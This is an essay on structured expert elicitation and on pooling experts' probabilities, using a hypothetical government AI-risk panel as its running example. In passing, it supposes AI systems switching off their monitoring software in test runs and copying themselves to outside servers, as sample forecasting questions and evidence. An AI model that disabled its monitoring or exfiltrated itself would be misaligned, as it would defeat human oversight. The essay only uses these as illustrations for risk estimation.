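The rate of pure time preference, δ, is the yearly rate at which a government should discount people's welfare merely because it comes later. Growth, g, is the yearly increase in consumption per person. The elasticity, η, describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Growth is a forecast, while time preference and, to a large extent, the elasticity are value judgments.

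The researchers also asked for a forecast of the risk-free interest rate, a recommended discount rate, and the weight a government should give to justice between generations as opposed to expected returns on financial assets.

| Question | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth (g) | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2% to 5% |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2% | 2.4% | 0% to 6% |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% to 8% |
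| Elasticity (η) | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Weight on justice | 70% | 61.5% | 0% to 100% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 0% to 10% |

The experts disagreed about both values and forecasts. About 80% of them wanted a government to consider justice as well as financial returns. Someone who considered only returns would typically recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than someone who considered only justice. If Weitzman's respondents thought similarly, most of their answers were mixtures, and neither formula fits them. Freeman and Groom recommend a mixed method for ethical answers that contain a forecast, such as a forecast of growth, and find that it also makes the rate decline more slowly.

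When experts answer separately about growth and time preference, an organizer can treat the growth forecasts as evidence about one unknown number and the views on time preference as a difference in values. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, propose a way to combine views that differ in this second way. They compare time preference to the death penalty, about which reasonable people can disagree, and give each view on time preference equal weight. When they combine Stern's rate of time preference, 0.1%, with Nordhaus's, 1.5%, the resulting rate starts at 0.8% and declines toward 0.1%. The social cost of carbon it implies lies between the values that the two original rates would give.

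Splitting the question did not remove all the ambiguity. Drupp and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have understood the elasticity differently, since it can express a dislike of inequality between generations, of inequality among people alive today, or of risk. The components also failed to explain most of the recommendations. When the researchers put each expert's own numbers into the Ramsey rule, the result matched that expert's recommended rate in only 36 cases. On average the rule gave 3.5%, more than a percentage point above what the experts recommended. Many commented that the rule leaves out considerations such as uncertainty about growth and the increasing scarcity of natural goods. Heilmann's *Values in Time Discounting* (2017) argues that the methods of discounting entangle facts and values. If so, no questionnaire could separate them completely.

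### Does agreement on 2% settle the dispute?

Drupp and colleagues also asked each expert for the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. Although the recommended rates ran from 0% to 10%, 77% of the experts had a range that included 2%. Fewer would accept Stern's rate of 1.4% (58%) or Nordhaus's 4.5% (31%). Some rate between 1% and 3% was acceptable to 92%, but this is weaker agreement, because an expert who accepts nothing above 1% and one who accepts nothing below 3% would both count toward it.

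For a government that needs a rate now, the 77% is more useful than an average. It measures how many experts would accept a particular policy, and one can calculate it without knowing whether they gave judgments or forecasts. It does not show that they agree on anything else. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found that ten of eleven philosophers would accept 2% too. The 77% also leaves open whether the rate should decline over time, which 20 of the economists raised in their comments.

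Agreement on the number can also disappear when circumstances change. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2% a year. One has a time preference of zero and an elasticity of 1, and the other has a time preference of 1% and an elasticity of 0.5. By the Ramsey rule, both recommend 2%, and both would pay about $135,000 today to prevent $1 million of damage in a century. Then new evidence convinces them that there will be no growth. The first economist's rate drops to zero and the second's to 1%, so the first would now pay the full $1 million and the second only $368,000. A government that had recorded only "2%" would have to consult them again, unless it had also recorded each economist's time preference and elasticity, from which it could calculate the new rates itself.

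## Can the question be settled before experts give numbers?

Drupp and colleagues split Weitzman's question into parts before sending out their survey. Guides to structured elicitation recommend much preparation of this kind, but they differ on how much of it should involve the experts.

### Preparing the question

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, list four tasks that come before an elicitation: defining the decision, specifying objectives, developing a conceptual model and identifying its variables. The organizer then tests the wording before asking the experts. The government office with the AI panel could follow these steps.

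1. **Define the decision.** The office can pay for one of three programs next year: screening orders for synthetic DNA, income support for people who lose their jobs, or a team that can shut down AI systems in an emergency.
2. **List the objectives.** It wants to prevent deaths, protect incomes and keep public services under human direction.
3. **Draw a conceptual model.** This is a diagram of what influences what. One chain might run from AI that helps people make pathogens, through attempted attacks, to deaths. Experts from all three fields add whatever is missing.
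4. **Choose the quantities.** The office picks the uncertain quantities that could change its decision, such as deaths from attacks with and without screening.
5. **Pilot the wording.** People who will not serve on the panel answer a draft and explain how they read it.
6. **Elicit the probabilities.**

By the fourth step, the office no longer needs to ask about "serious harm", because it needs separate numbers for each of the three programs to compare them. It still has to decide how many lost jobs matter as much as one death. That decision belongs to the second step, where the panel's expertise gives the panel no special authority.

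Hanea and colleagues assume their readers have completed the first four steps, and they leave out methods for formulating the problem. An organizer could follow such a guide faithfully and still ask the office's original question. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* gives experts a larger role, with a seven-step procedure that can also cover qualitative issues, such as where to draw the system's boundaries and how to structure the model.

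The pilot can catch a lot of ambiguity. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, consider ambiguity "almost certainly present" in the draft questions and recommend piloting them with one or two experts in the subject. For the AI panel, the office needs at least one tester from each field. If the only tester were another labor economist, they would probably read "serious harm" as unemployment and report that the question was clear.

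Experts can disagree about what even familiar words mean. In his talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan describes how members of a scientific advisory board at the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" differed between members by a factor of about 10,000.

A discussion can be enough to settle the question. In a European assessment of pesticide residues, experts had to say how much an estimate would change if they had "perfect information". *Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides* reports that they first agreed on what the phrase covered, including what people eat, how processing changes the residues, and a perfect set of toxicity studies. Without that agreement, one expert might have imagined better food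 surveys while another imagined better toxicology.

Readers of an elicitation often can't check any of this. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), a task force report for the health economics society ISPOR, cites a review of 25 company submissions to the British body that appraises new treatments. Experts supplied numbers for 173 parameters across 23 of the submissions, but only four gave specific details of the method, such as the questionnaire.

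### When experts can object to the question

Soares and colleagues compare five standard procedures. Four of them are also widely used outside health care, and they give experts different opportunities to say that a question is unclear or is the wrong one.

| Method | How it works | When experts can object |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Experts answer alone, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, over several rounds | Between rounds, in writing, if the organizer circulates their reasons |
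| Sheffield framework (SHELF) | Experts answer alone, then a facilitator leads them toward one group answer | In the discussion after the first answers |
| IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") | Experts answer alone, discuss the anonymous answers and answer alone again; the organizer averages the second set | In the discussion between the two answers |
| Classical Model | Experts also answer test questions whose answers the organizer can check, and those who do better can get more weight | At a briefing or workshop before anyone answers |

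Suppose the AI office had used each method with its original question. In a Delphi that shares numbers without reasons, the economist would learn that the other two said 5% and 10%, and might lower her 40% out of respect for them. The three answers would then be closer together, but the experts would still be thinking about different events. A version developed by the European Food Safety Authority circulates anonymous reasons along with the numbers. The economist would then read about a pathogen and could notice that the experts had different events in mind.

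In a SHELF discussion the misunderstanding would probably come out within minutes, since the facilitator's job is to explore why the answers differ. But SHELF also aims to produce a single distribution. If the experts can't agree, they consider how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views. This makes sense when they disagree about one event, but here the observer would have three events to describe, and the facilitator would have to stop and rewrite the question.

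IDEA lets experts correct a misreading through discussion without having to agree on a number, because their final answers are private. Soares and colleagues describe this discussion as part of the procedure, but they also note in their comparison that interaction "may, or may not, happen".

The test questions in risk analyst Roger Cooke's Classical Model would not reveal the problem, because they must have definite answers to be scored. The economist could do very well on questions about past unemployment and still interpret "serious harm" in her own way. An organizer using this method has to find the ambiguity beforehand, through the dry run or a group meeting.

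Hanea and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to show whether IDEA, SHELF or the Classical Model works best, so any argument that one of them handles disagreement about the question better has to be based on its procedure. An organizer can also combine steps from more than one. If the panel's experts come from different fields, it seems wise to have them discuss the question before they first answer it, and again after they see how far apart their answers are.

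The guides' advice on "framing" does little to settle the question. All five procedures in the task force's comparison come with the recommendation to ask for the upper and lower bounds first. This keeps experts from fixing on a best guess and adjusting it too little, but it doesn't show what they are estimating.

### Asking about things people could observe

Experts may understand a question but reject the theory behind it. American nuclear regulators faced this problem in a study of severe reactor accidents published in 1991. Cooke (2012) reports in *Uncertainty analysis comes to integrated assessment models for climate change…and conversely* that experts disagreed sharply about the physics inside the containment building after the reactor vessel fails. An expert can't sensibly give a range for a parameter in a model she thinks is wrong. The study therefore asked only about the results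 of possible observations.

In the 1990s, a joint European and American project applied the same rule to the spread of radioactive material after an accident. By Cooke's count, 69 experts on nine panels assessed 2,036 quantities, at a cost of $7 million in 2010 dollars. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes*, count eight panels and 1,920 questions.

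One panel dealt with the plume that drifts downwind from a damaged plant. A common model gives its sideways spread σ at a distance x as

σ(x) = A × x^B,

where A and B are constants. Few experts have an intuition about A and B, and some would use another equation. But anyone who studies plumes can say how wide one is likely to be 1 km and 10 km from the plant. The project asked for the spread at several distances, and the experts could use whatever model they liked to work it out.

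The analysts then recovered A and B from the answers, a step called probabilistic inversion. If an expert were certain that the spread is 100 m at 1 km and 800 m at 10 km, this would be simple algebra. The spread grows eightfold when the distance grows tenfold, so B is the base-10 logarithm of 8, about 0.90, and A comes out at about 0.195. Real experts gave a median and a 90% range for each quantity. In that case an analyst can

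- draw thousands of candidate pairs of A and B,
- calculate the spread that each pair implies at every distance,
- weight the pairs so that the implied spreads at the first distance match the expert's median and range,
- do the same for the other distances in turn, and repeat until the match is about right everywhere.

The weighted pairs are then a probability distribution for A and B, although the expert never mentioned either.

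The project took several steps to make sure everyone answered the same question. Outside experts tested the questionnaires, and the organizers revised them. At a first meeting, each panel reviewed all the questions and could have them changed. The organizers also specified what the ranges should cover. For radioactive particles settling from dry air, experts had to allow for unstated conditions such as humidity and air temperature. Without that instruction, one expert might have assumed average humidity and given a narrow range, while another allowed for all weather and gave a wide one, even if they agreed about the physics. The panelists then had six to ten weeks to prepare their answers and written reasons. At a second meeting, most panels compared approaches without revealing numbers, and each expert then gave final answers in private.

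Independent experts were much less sure than the people who had built the models. Cooke reports that the modelers' earlier ranges were often narrower by a factor of ten or more. The difference could come from asking about observable quantities, from asking different people, or from both, but it suggests that a model's builders should not be the only ones to judge its uncertainty.

The plume also shows a flaw in the clairvoyance test. A and B are constants only in a perfectly steady wind. In real weather they don't exist, so even someone who knew everything could not report them. Cooke proposes a more practical test of whether the person asking can say how to measure the quantity. "How well do AI systems share human values?" fails this test until someone names a measurement. One question that passes is "In what share of these 1,000 test runs will the system switch off its monitoring software?",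 which people with opposite theories about what AI systems want can both answer.

A weakness of inversion is that the recovered values depend on the equation the analyst chose, so the Dutch environmental assessment agency, PBL, advises checking the model's structure. For Weitzman's survey on discounting, Cooke suggests asking economists for the right discount rate if growth were 1.5%, 2.5% or 3.5%, then using the Ramsey rule to work back to time preference and elasticity. In his illustration, the mean answers are 2.5%, 3% and 5%. Under the rule, equal steps in growth should produce equal steps in the discount rate, but these means rise by half a point and then by two points. No values of time preference and elasticity fit all three, so the inversion can only be approximate. With real answers, such a misfit would suggest that the economists were not reasoning by the rule.

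### Keeping rival models apart

When experts with different models have answered the same question, Morgan generally prefers to display the whole range of answers rather than combine them. He warns that if their models of the science are very different, the combined distribution "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment". David Keith, who worked with him on climate elicitations, has also argued against combining in such cases.

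Cooke agrees that a study should report the individual opinions, but thinks large studies also have to combine them. In the nuclear project, the results of one panel fed into the work of the next. Without combining opinions, the analysts would have had to run a separate analysis for every possible selection of one expert from each panel, or 67 million analyses. Goossens and Cooke report that the project gave all experts equal weight, partly so that the result would include different modeling perspectives.

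Morgan also describes two ways to find out which models the experts have in mind. In the first, each expert sorts cards naming factors that may influence the quantity, using blank cards to add or merge factors. The expert sorts them first by strength of influence, then by how much each factor adds to the uncertainty. An AI panelist who wrote "competition between companies" on a blank card and put it at the top would reveal a lot about how she frames the question. In the second, used in work on formaldehyde and cancer, experts judged how likely each of several rival biological models was to be correct.

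Earthquake specialists have built a procedure around this second idea. A seismic hazard study estimates how often the ground at a site, such as a nuclear plant, will shake harder than a given level. Geologists disagree about where the faults are, how often they slip and how shaking fades with distance. In 1997, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) set out a way to handle these disputes in a report published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) gives the more recent guidance.

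The process assigns people different roles. Proponents argue for a particular model and defend it against criticism at workshops. Evaluators question them and compare the models with the data. Integrators then describe the uncertainty, covering the range of technically defensible views regardless of which they favor. The same person may be both evaluator and integrator, but a proponent who takes on these roles has to stop advocating.

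The result is a logic tree. Each fork is a disputed point, each branch is one position on it, and the weights of the branches at a fork add up to one. Suppose there are two models of the faults, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and two models of how shaking fades, with weights of 0.5 each. The tree has four paths, and the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. The hazard figures below are invented.

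| Path | Weight | Yearly chance of strong shaking | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault model 1, fading model 1 | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 in 10,000 |
| Fault model 1, fading model 2 | 0.3 | 3 in 10,000 | 0.9 in 10,000 |
| Fault model 2, fading model 1 | 0.2 | 4 in 10,000 | 0.8 in 10,000 |
| Fault model 2, fading model 2 | 0.2 | 12 in 10,000 | 2.4 in 10,000 |

The mean is 4.4 in 10,000. The tree shows what the mean alone does not, that more than half of the mean comes from one path with a weight of only 0.2 and that new evidence against the second fault model would lower the estimate a lot.

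The method requires every path to end in the same event, and all four paths here end in strong shaking at the site. The AI office could draw a tree with one branch for each panelist and a weight of one third on each. The mean would again be 18.3%, but it would be no more meaningful than before because the branches would not all end in the same event.

### A case where experts counted events differently

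Experts can disagree about what an event is and still give numbers that can be combined, as long as the disagreement concerns an intermediate step. In 1995 and 1996 the US Department of Energy asked a panel how likely it was that a volcano would disrupt the nuclear waste repository proposed for Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Coppersmith, a consultant who co-wrote the 2018 guidelines, describes the study as one of the first to apply the SSHAC method.

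To estimate how often volcanoes erupt in the region, the experts had to count past eruptions, but it is not obvious what counts as one, because a group of cones may come from a single volcanic event or from several. The Civilian Radioactive Waste Management System's *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* contains a separate logic tree for each expert, with branches for the number of events, their geometry, the relevant period and much else. According to the report's summary of one expert's views, chemical differences between rocks might not be enough by themselves to show that there had been separate events. That expert used the chemistry mainly to set minimum, maximum and most likely counts, and allowed for events that had left no visible trace.

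Every tree led to the same final quantity, the yearly chance that volcanic activity would reach the repository, so the panel did not need a common count. The experts' estimate of that chance was about one in 63 million.

Averaging the counts first would have been a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one expert interprets the rocks as evidence of one large event every million years, with a 10% chance of hitting the site. Another interprets the same rocks as five small events, each with a 2% chance. Both expect 0.1 hits per million years. If an analyst averages the counts (three events) and the chances (6%) and then multiplies them, the result is 0.18, which is 80% higher than the figure both experts accept. Morgan advises never combining experts' distributions when they will go into a nonlinear model, and even multiplying two uncertain inputs can produce this kind of error.

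AI experts could handle "incidents" in the same way. One expert might count a week of related cyberattacks as one incident and another might count it as fifty, and each could use their own definition to estimate an outcome such as yearly financial losses. The AI panel's problem is harder because its members differ about the final outcome.

### What a precise question leaves out

The obvious remedy is to write a precise question about each outcome, but a precise question can exclude events that matter to the decision. In Morgan's example, he asks a colleague how long a drive to the airport will take in normal traffic, with no major accidents, ice storms or presidential motorcades. The colleague can give a clear answer, but if Morgan wants to know when to leave, the excluded events are some of the most likely reasons he would miss his flight.

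The same thing happens to the security specialist's 10%. She was thinking of an attack in which someone uses AI to kill a great many people. The office might turn this into the following question:

> Will any national government publish a report by December 31, 2041, concluding that a single biological or chemical attack between 2027 and 2039 killed at least 10,000 people, and that the attackers used a machine-learning system to design or produce the agent?

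A clairvoyant could answer this question by looking through government reports, without asking what "a great many" means or how much AI has to contribute.

Suppose the specialist now answers 4%, though she is no more optimistic than before. Only three percentage points of her original 10% came from attacks that would lead to such a report. Another four came from attacks that no government would publicly trace to AI, because the attackers were never caught or the findings were secret. Two came from a series of smaller attacks, and one from a cyberattack on hospitals and power grids. The new 4% also includes one point for a government falsely accusing an enemy, which she had never worried about. If the office replaced 10% with 4% in its plans, it would be acting as though the danger had fallen by more than half.

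The office can measure the gap by asking her two more questions. How likely is it that the attack she fears has happened if the answer to the precise question turns out to be yes, and how likely if it is no? Writing H for the attack she fears and Q for a "yes" to the precise question, her answers should satisfy

P(H) = P(H | Q) × P(Q) + P(H | not Q) × P(not Q).

With her numbers, this is 75% × 4% + 7.3% × 96%, or 10%. Seven of the ten percentage points come from the second term, so the precise question misses most of what she is worried about. Her two extra answers still refer to a vague event, so nobody will be able to score them in 2041, but the office can use them to decide whether to trust the precise question as a substitute or write a better one.

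Several precise questions would cover more of the risk than one. The office could add a question about cyberattacks and another about total deaths from smaller attacks, although splitting a risk into more categories can change the probabilities that people give. It could also ask the panelists to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would probably change their minds, and focus on wording those.

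## Does the way outcomes are divided change the combined probability?

An organizer who replaces a vague question with several precise ones has to choose a list of outcomes, and that choice can change the combined probability in two ways. People tend to give different probabilities when they see different categories. Even if they didn't, some pooling formulas give one result when the organizer merges categories before pooling and another when she merges them afterward. (Mathematicians call merging the categories of a partition coarsening, and splitting them refinement.)

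### How the list changes the answers

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree (a diagram of the ways something can go wrong) for a car that won't start, and asked them to divide 100 failures among the branches. One group saw six causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh branch, "all other problems". Two other groups saw shorter trees that left out three of the six causes, so "all other problems" had to cover those as well. The researchers later gave the full tree and one of the shorter trees to professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience.

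People who saw a short tree gave "all other problems" a far smaller share than the full-tree group gave to "all other problems" and the causes missing from the short tree together. The two shares would have been equal if people had allowed for those missing causes.

| Group and missing causes | Share "all other problems" should have had | Share it got |
|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
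| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The rest went to the causes still listed. Among students, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% in the first short tree. The mechanics did somewhat better than the students, but only 13 of them saw the full tree and 16 the short one. *Fault Trees* (1978), the original article, also reports that people gave a cause more importance when it appeared as two branches instead of one.

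Slovic and colleagues thought that people overlook possibilities that aren't listed. That is probably part of the explanation, but Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed that it cannot be all of it. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, describe one of the experiments, in which people judged how likely it was that a business school other than Wharton would top the next *Business Week* ranking. Reminding them that this meant "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school" did not raise the probability, but giving each of those schools its own line raised the total.

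Another experiment tested members of the Decision Analysis Society, some of whom advise others on how to elicit probabilities. They assigned probabilities to five ranges for the number of members the society would have in five years. For half of them, the highest range was "more than 1,000". For the other half, the lowest range was "1,000 or less" and the other four divided up the numbers above 1,000. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second. This difference can't be explained by people misunderstanding the event or forgetting that the society could have more than 1,000 members.

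Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from an ignorance prior, which gives each of n categories a probability of 1/n, and then adjust too little for what they know. The ignorance prior for more than 1,000 members was 20% in the first group and 80% in the second, and the groups' answers differed in the direction expected from these priors.

People who know more about a subject should depend less on the equal shares, and Fox and Clemen found that they do. They asked business students where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year, again giving different students different ranges. For the Jakarta index, about which the median student claimed to know nothing, the median probability of a close at 4,000 or below was 25% when this was one of four ranges and 75% when it was split into three of the four, which are exactly the equal shares. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the corresponding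 figures were 25% and 50%.

The wording of a question can suggest categories even if it doesn't list them. In a study by Fox and Rottenstreich, students gave a median probability of 30% that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, but only 15% that the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday. The first wording brings to mind two possibilities and the second seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated the study with 603 Americans and got 24% and 15%. They also found the effect in a question about a job candidate, but not in one about companies or in a choice between bets. They concluded that the effect is real but weaker and more dependent on context than the original study implied.

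This research gives a reason to doubt the similar medians for the five named AI catastrophe scenarios in the 2020 survey of researchers, since a pull toward equal shares could explain the similarity. But everyone saw the same six categories, so the survey cannot show how much the list affected their answers.

Splitting an attribute also affects how much weight people give it. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe a study in which business students weighed the attributes of a job. One group gave "job security" a weight of 0.30 as a single attribute. Another group saw it split into "stability of the firm" and "personal job security", and gave the two parts 0.20 and 0.24, or 0.44 together. An office that lists "wages" and "employment" separately but puts all deaths under one heading may favor income support simply because of how its form is laid out.

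### Asking with more than one list

An organizer can check for this effect by asking about the same event with different lists. If half the panel sees one list and half sees another, and the answers hardly differ, the choice of list probably did little harm. If they do differ, a simple model can help to correct them. Clemen and Ulu's *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a stated probability as a mixture of the person's underlying belief and the equal shares. One can write such a mixture as

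stated probability = λ × k/n + (1 − λ) × p,

where n is the number of categories on the list, k is the number that make up the event, p is the underlying belief, and λ measures the pull toward equal shares. Two lists give two equations, which is enough to find both λ and p.

For the Decision Analysis Society, the equations are 12% = λ × 20% + (1 − λ) × p and 27% = λ × 80% + (1 − λ) × p, which give λ = 0.25 and p = 9.3%. For the NASDAQ answers, λ is 0.5 and p is 25%. For the Jakarta index, λ is 1, so p drops out and no correction can recover it, presumably because the students had no belief about the index. These figures are only illustrations, since they treat the medians of two groups as the answers of one person.

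The pull matters most for improbable events, including many of the risks that worry AI panels. Suppose an expert's underlying probability of serious harm is 10%, and λ is 0.25. If the categories are "harm" and "no harm", the expert will give harm a probability of 20%. If the categories are five kinds of harm and "no harm", the expert's probabilities for the five kinds will add up to 28%. Adding more experts does not help, because the same list pulls all their estimates in the same direction.

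When one person is asked about several lists, earlier answers can influence later ones. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) found in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* that this anchoring persisted even with careful questionnaire design. They recommend estimating the biases with a model and correcting for them.

### Merging before or after pooling

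The list of outcomes can change the combined probability even when the experts are coherent and ignore how the list is laid out. Suppose two experts divide the future into "misuse", "loss of control" and "neither". If both harms happen, only the first to occur counts. Both experts put the chance of harm at 50%, but they expect different harms.

| | Misuse | Loss of control | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
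| Expert 1 | 49% | 1% | 50% |
| Expert 2 | 1% | 49% | 50% |
| Linear pool | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Logarithmic pool | 10.9% | 10.9% | 78.1% |

With equal weights, the linear pool gives a 50% probability of harm whether the organizer adds up the two harms before or after pooling. The order matters for the logarithmic pool. If she merges the harms first, each expert gives 50% to "harm" and 50% to "neither", so the pool also gives 50%. If she pools first, the geometric mean is √(0.49 × 0.01) = 0.07 for misuse, 0.07 for loss of control, and 0.5 for "neither". The three add up to 0.64 and the two harms to 0.14, so the pooled probability of harm is 0.14 ÷ 0.64, or about 22%.

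The geometric mean of two unequal numbers is always below their ordinary mean, and far below it for numbers as different as 49% and 1%. The geometric mean for "neither" stays at 50% because both experts give it that probability, so its share grows when the organizer rescales the results. The probability of harm drops to 22% only because the experts disagree about which harm to expect. If both had split their 50% between the harms in the same proportions, the logarithmic pool would also have given 50% in either order.

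An organizer could also raise the figure. Suppose she splits "neither" into "AI progress stalls" and "AI progress continues safely", to which Expert 1 gives 49% and 1%, and Expert 2 gives 1% and 49%. All four categories then have a geometric mean of 0.07, so harm returns to 50%. If she then merges the two harms but keeps the two safe futures separate, harm rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.64, or 78%. By choosing the categories, she can make the logarithmic pool put harm at 22%, 50% or 78%, even though the experts have not changed their minds.

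### Why only a linear pool avoids this

The statistician Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that, with three or more outcomes, only linear pools give the same result whether one merges outcomes before or after pooling. Here is a sketch of the argument for the two experts.

1. Merge everything except misuse into "not misuse". Each expert's opinion is now a single number, the probability of misuse. Pooling these merged opinions must give the same result as pooling the full ones, so the combined probability of misuse can depend only on the experts' probabilities of misuse. The same is true of every other event.
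2. Assume that an event gets a combined probability of zero if every expert gives it zero. Suppose loss of control is such an event. Then "misuse or loss of control" must have the same combined probability as misuse alone, and the experts' numbers for the two events are also the same. By comparing events in this way, one can show that a single function F turns the experts' numbers into the combined probability for every event.
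3. Let the experts give misuse x₁ and x₂, and loss of control y₁ and y₂. The combined probability of "misuse or loss of control" is F(x₁ + y₁, x₂ + y₂) if one merges first, and F(x₁, x₂) + F(y₁, y₂) if one pools first. These have to be equal for all possible numbers. The only functions that satisfy this and stay between 0 and 1 have the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights that are not negative. Since a certain event must get probability 1, the weights sum to 1.

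The second step needs its mild assumption because without it, a rule that ignored the experts and always reported the same fixed probabilities would also pass the test. The theorem requires at least three outcomes because with only two there is nothing to merge, so the logarithmic pool passes too.

The theorem covers how probabilities are pooled, not how experts arrive at them. A linear pool gives consistent results if each expert's probability for "harm" equals the sum of their probabilities for the kinds of harm. If a longer list of harms makes the experts raise that sum, the pooled probability will also rise.

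### An argument about three experts

Alex Mennen made a similar objection to logarithmic pooling in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose exactly one of three events, A, B and C, will happen. The first expert gives them 50%, 25% and 25%, the second 25%, 50% and 25%, and the third 25%, 25% and 50%. Many forecasters combine probabilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which amounts to logarithmic pooling with the two categories "A" and "not A". For A, the odds are 1:1, 1:3 and 1:3, so the combined probability is 32.5%. By symmetry, B and C also get 32.5%, so the three add up to only 97.4%, although one of them must happen.

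In *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, Jaime Sevilla replied that the mistake is to reduce three categories to two before pooling. With all three kept separate, the logarithmic pool gives each event one third. Sevilla compared this to a problem with evidence. Suppose a coin is fair, two-headed or two-tailed, and it lands heads. As one commenter on the post pointed out, this is evidence against "fair" if the only alternative you took seriously was a two-headed coin, and evidence for it if the only alternative was a two-tailed one. How strongly the toss supports "fair" over "not fair" therefore depends on how likely each kind of "not fair" was before the toss, and merging the alternatives discards that information.

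Mennen replied in the comments that the inconsistency arises because the experts disagree about how likely B and C are if A is false. These beliefs affect the calculation with three categories but not the one with two. The same explanation applies to the 49% and 1% example, where the experts disagree about which harm would occur if one did.

Sevilla's advice to pool first and merge later guarantees probabilities that add up. But it doesn't identify the right list of outcomes, as Sevilla acknowledges, and an organizer can always split an outcome further. In the example with two safe futures, someone who followed the advice would report 22% with three categories and 50% with four.

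### What the logarithmic pool does better

The main argument for logarithmic pooling concerns new evidence. Suppose a test shows AI systems copying themselves to outside servers, and the experts agree that this result is four times as likely if loss of control lies ahead as if it does not. By Bayes' rule, each expert should multiply their probability of loss of control by four, then rescale their three probabilities to sum to one. The office could pool these updated opinions or update the pooled opinion it already has.

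| | Misuse | Loss of control | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: update, then pool | 24% | 42% | 34% |
| Linear: pool, then update | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| Logarithmic: either order | 8% | 33% | 59% |

The order makes no difference to the logarithmic pool, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that no other pool has this property. Together with McConway's theorem, this means an organizer must give up one kind of consistency or the other unless she adopts a single expert's opinion.

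A group can lose money if its combined probability depends on whether it pools opinions before or after updating. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, extend to groups the argument that anyone with incoherent probabilities can be offered bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose the office uses a linear pool. Before the test, it would pay $57 for a ticket worth $100 if control is lost, with the sale cancelled if the test does not have the result described above. If the test does have that result, the office pools the experts' new opinions and sells the ticket back for $42, losing $15. By adding a suitable side bet on the test itself, a trader could make sure that the office loses whatever the result.

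An office that uses a linear pool can avoid this by pooling once and then updating the pooled numbers itself. This gives the same result as pooling the experts' updated opinions with new weights, 71% for Expert 2 and 29% for Expert 1. Expert 2 gets more weight because Expert 2 thought loss of control much more likely, and so gave the test result a higher probability than Expert 1 did. It seems reasonable to give more weight to the expert who was less surprised. This remedy works at least when the experts agree about what the evidence means. The logarithmic pool's dependence on the list of outcomes has no such remedy, because there is no natural place to stop splitting them.

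The case for logarithmic pooling is stronger for yes-or-no questions. Mennen acknowledges that averaging log odds has performed well in practice, and suggests this may be because better-informed forecasters give more extreme probabilities, which the method weights heavily. But good performance on yes-or-no questions does not show how well the method handles experts who agree on "harm" but disagree about what kind.

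### When the panel is split over the kind of harm

A government office with this panel needs a probability for each harm, to compare its programs, and perhaps one for harm in general. The linear pool gives consistent probabilities of 25% for each harm and 50% for harm in general. The logarithmic pool is a poor choice here because it is so sensitive to the 1% that each expert gave to the other's concern. If both experts had given it 0.01% instead, and moved the difference to their own concern, the logarithmic pool would put the probability of harm in general below 3%, although each expert would still put it at 50%.

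Still, the linear pool is not always closer to the truth. That depends on why the experts answered 1%.

If only one of the experts understands AI risk correctly and the office can't tell which, then 50% is the right probability of harm, because it would be 50% whichever expert is correct.

If each AI expert has good evidence against the other's concern, 50% is too high. Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, shows how to combine the judgments of experts who started from the same probabilities and then learned different things. If two people start at 50% and independent evidence brings each of them to 75%, their combined evidence supports 90%, but the linear and logarithmic pools both give 75%. Suppose the two AI experts both started with 25% for misuse, 25% for loss of control and 50% for neither. Expert 1 then studied ways to shut down AI systems and found them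 reliable, while Expert 2 studied the screening of DNA orders and found that it works. Dietrich's formula multiplies their current probabilities for each category, divides by the starting probability and rescales, which gives a 7% chance of harm, lower than either pool gives. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, likewise find that whether any form of averaging is right depends on how the experts' evidence is related.

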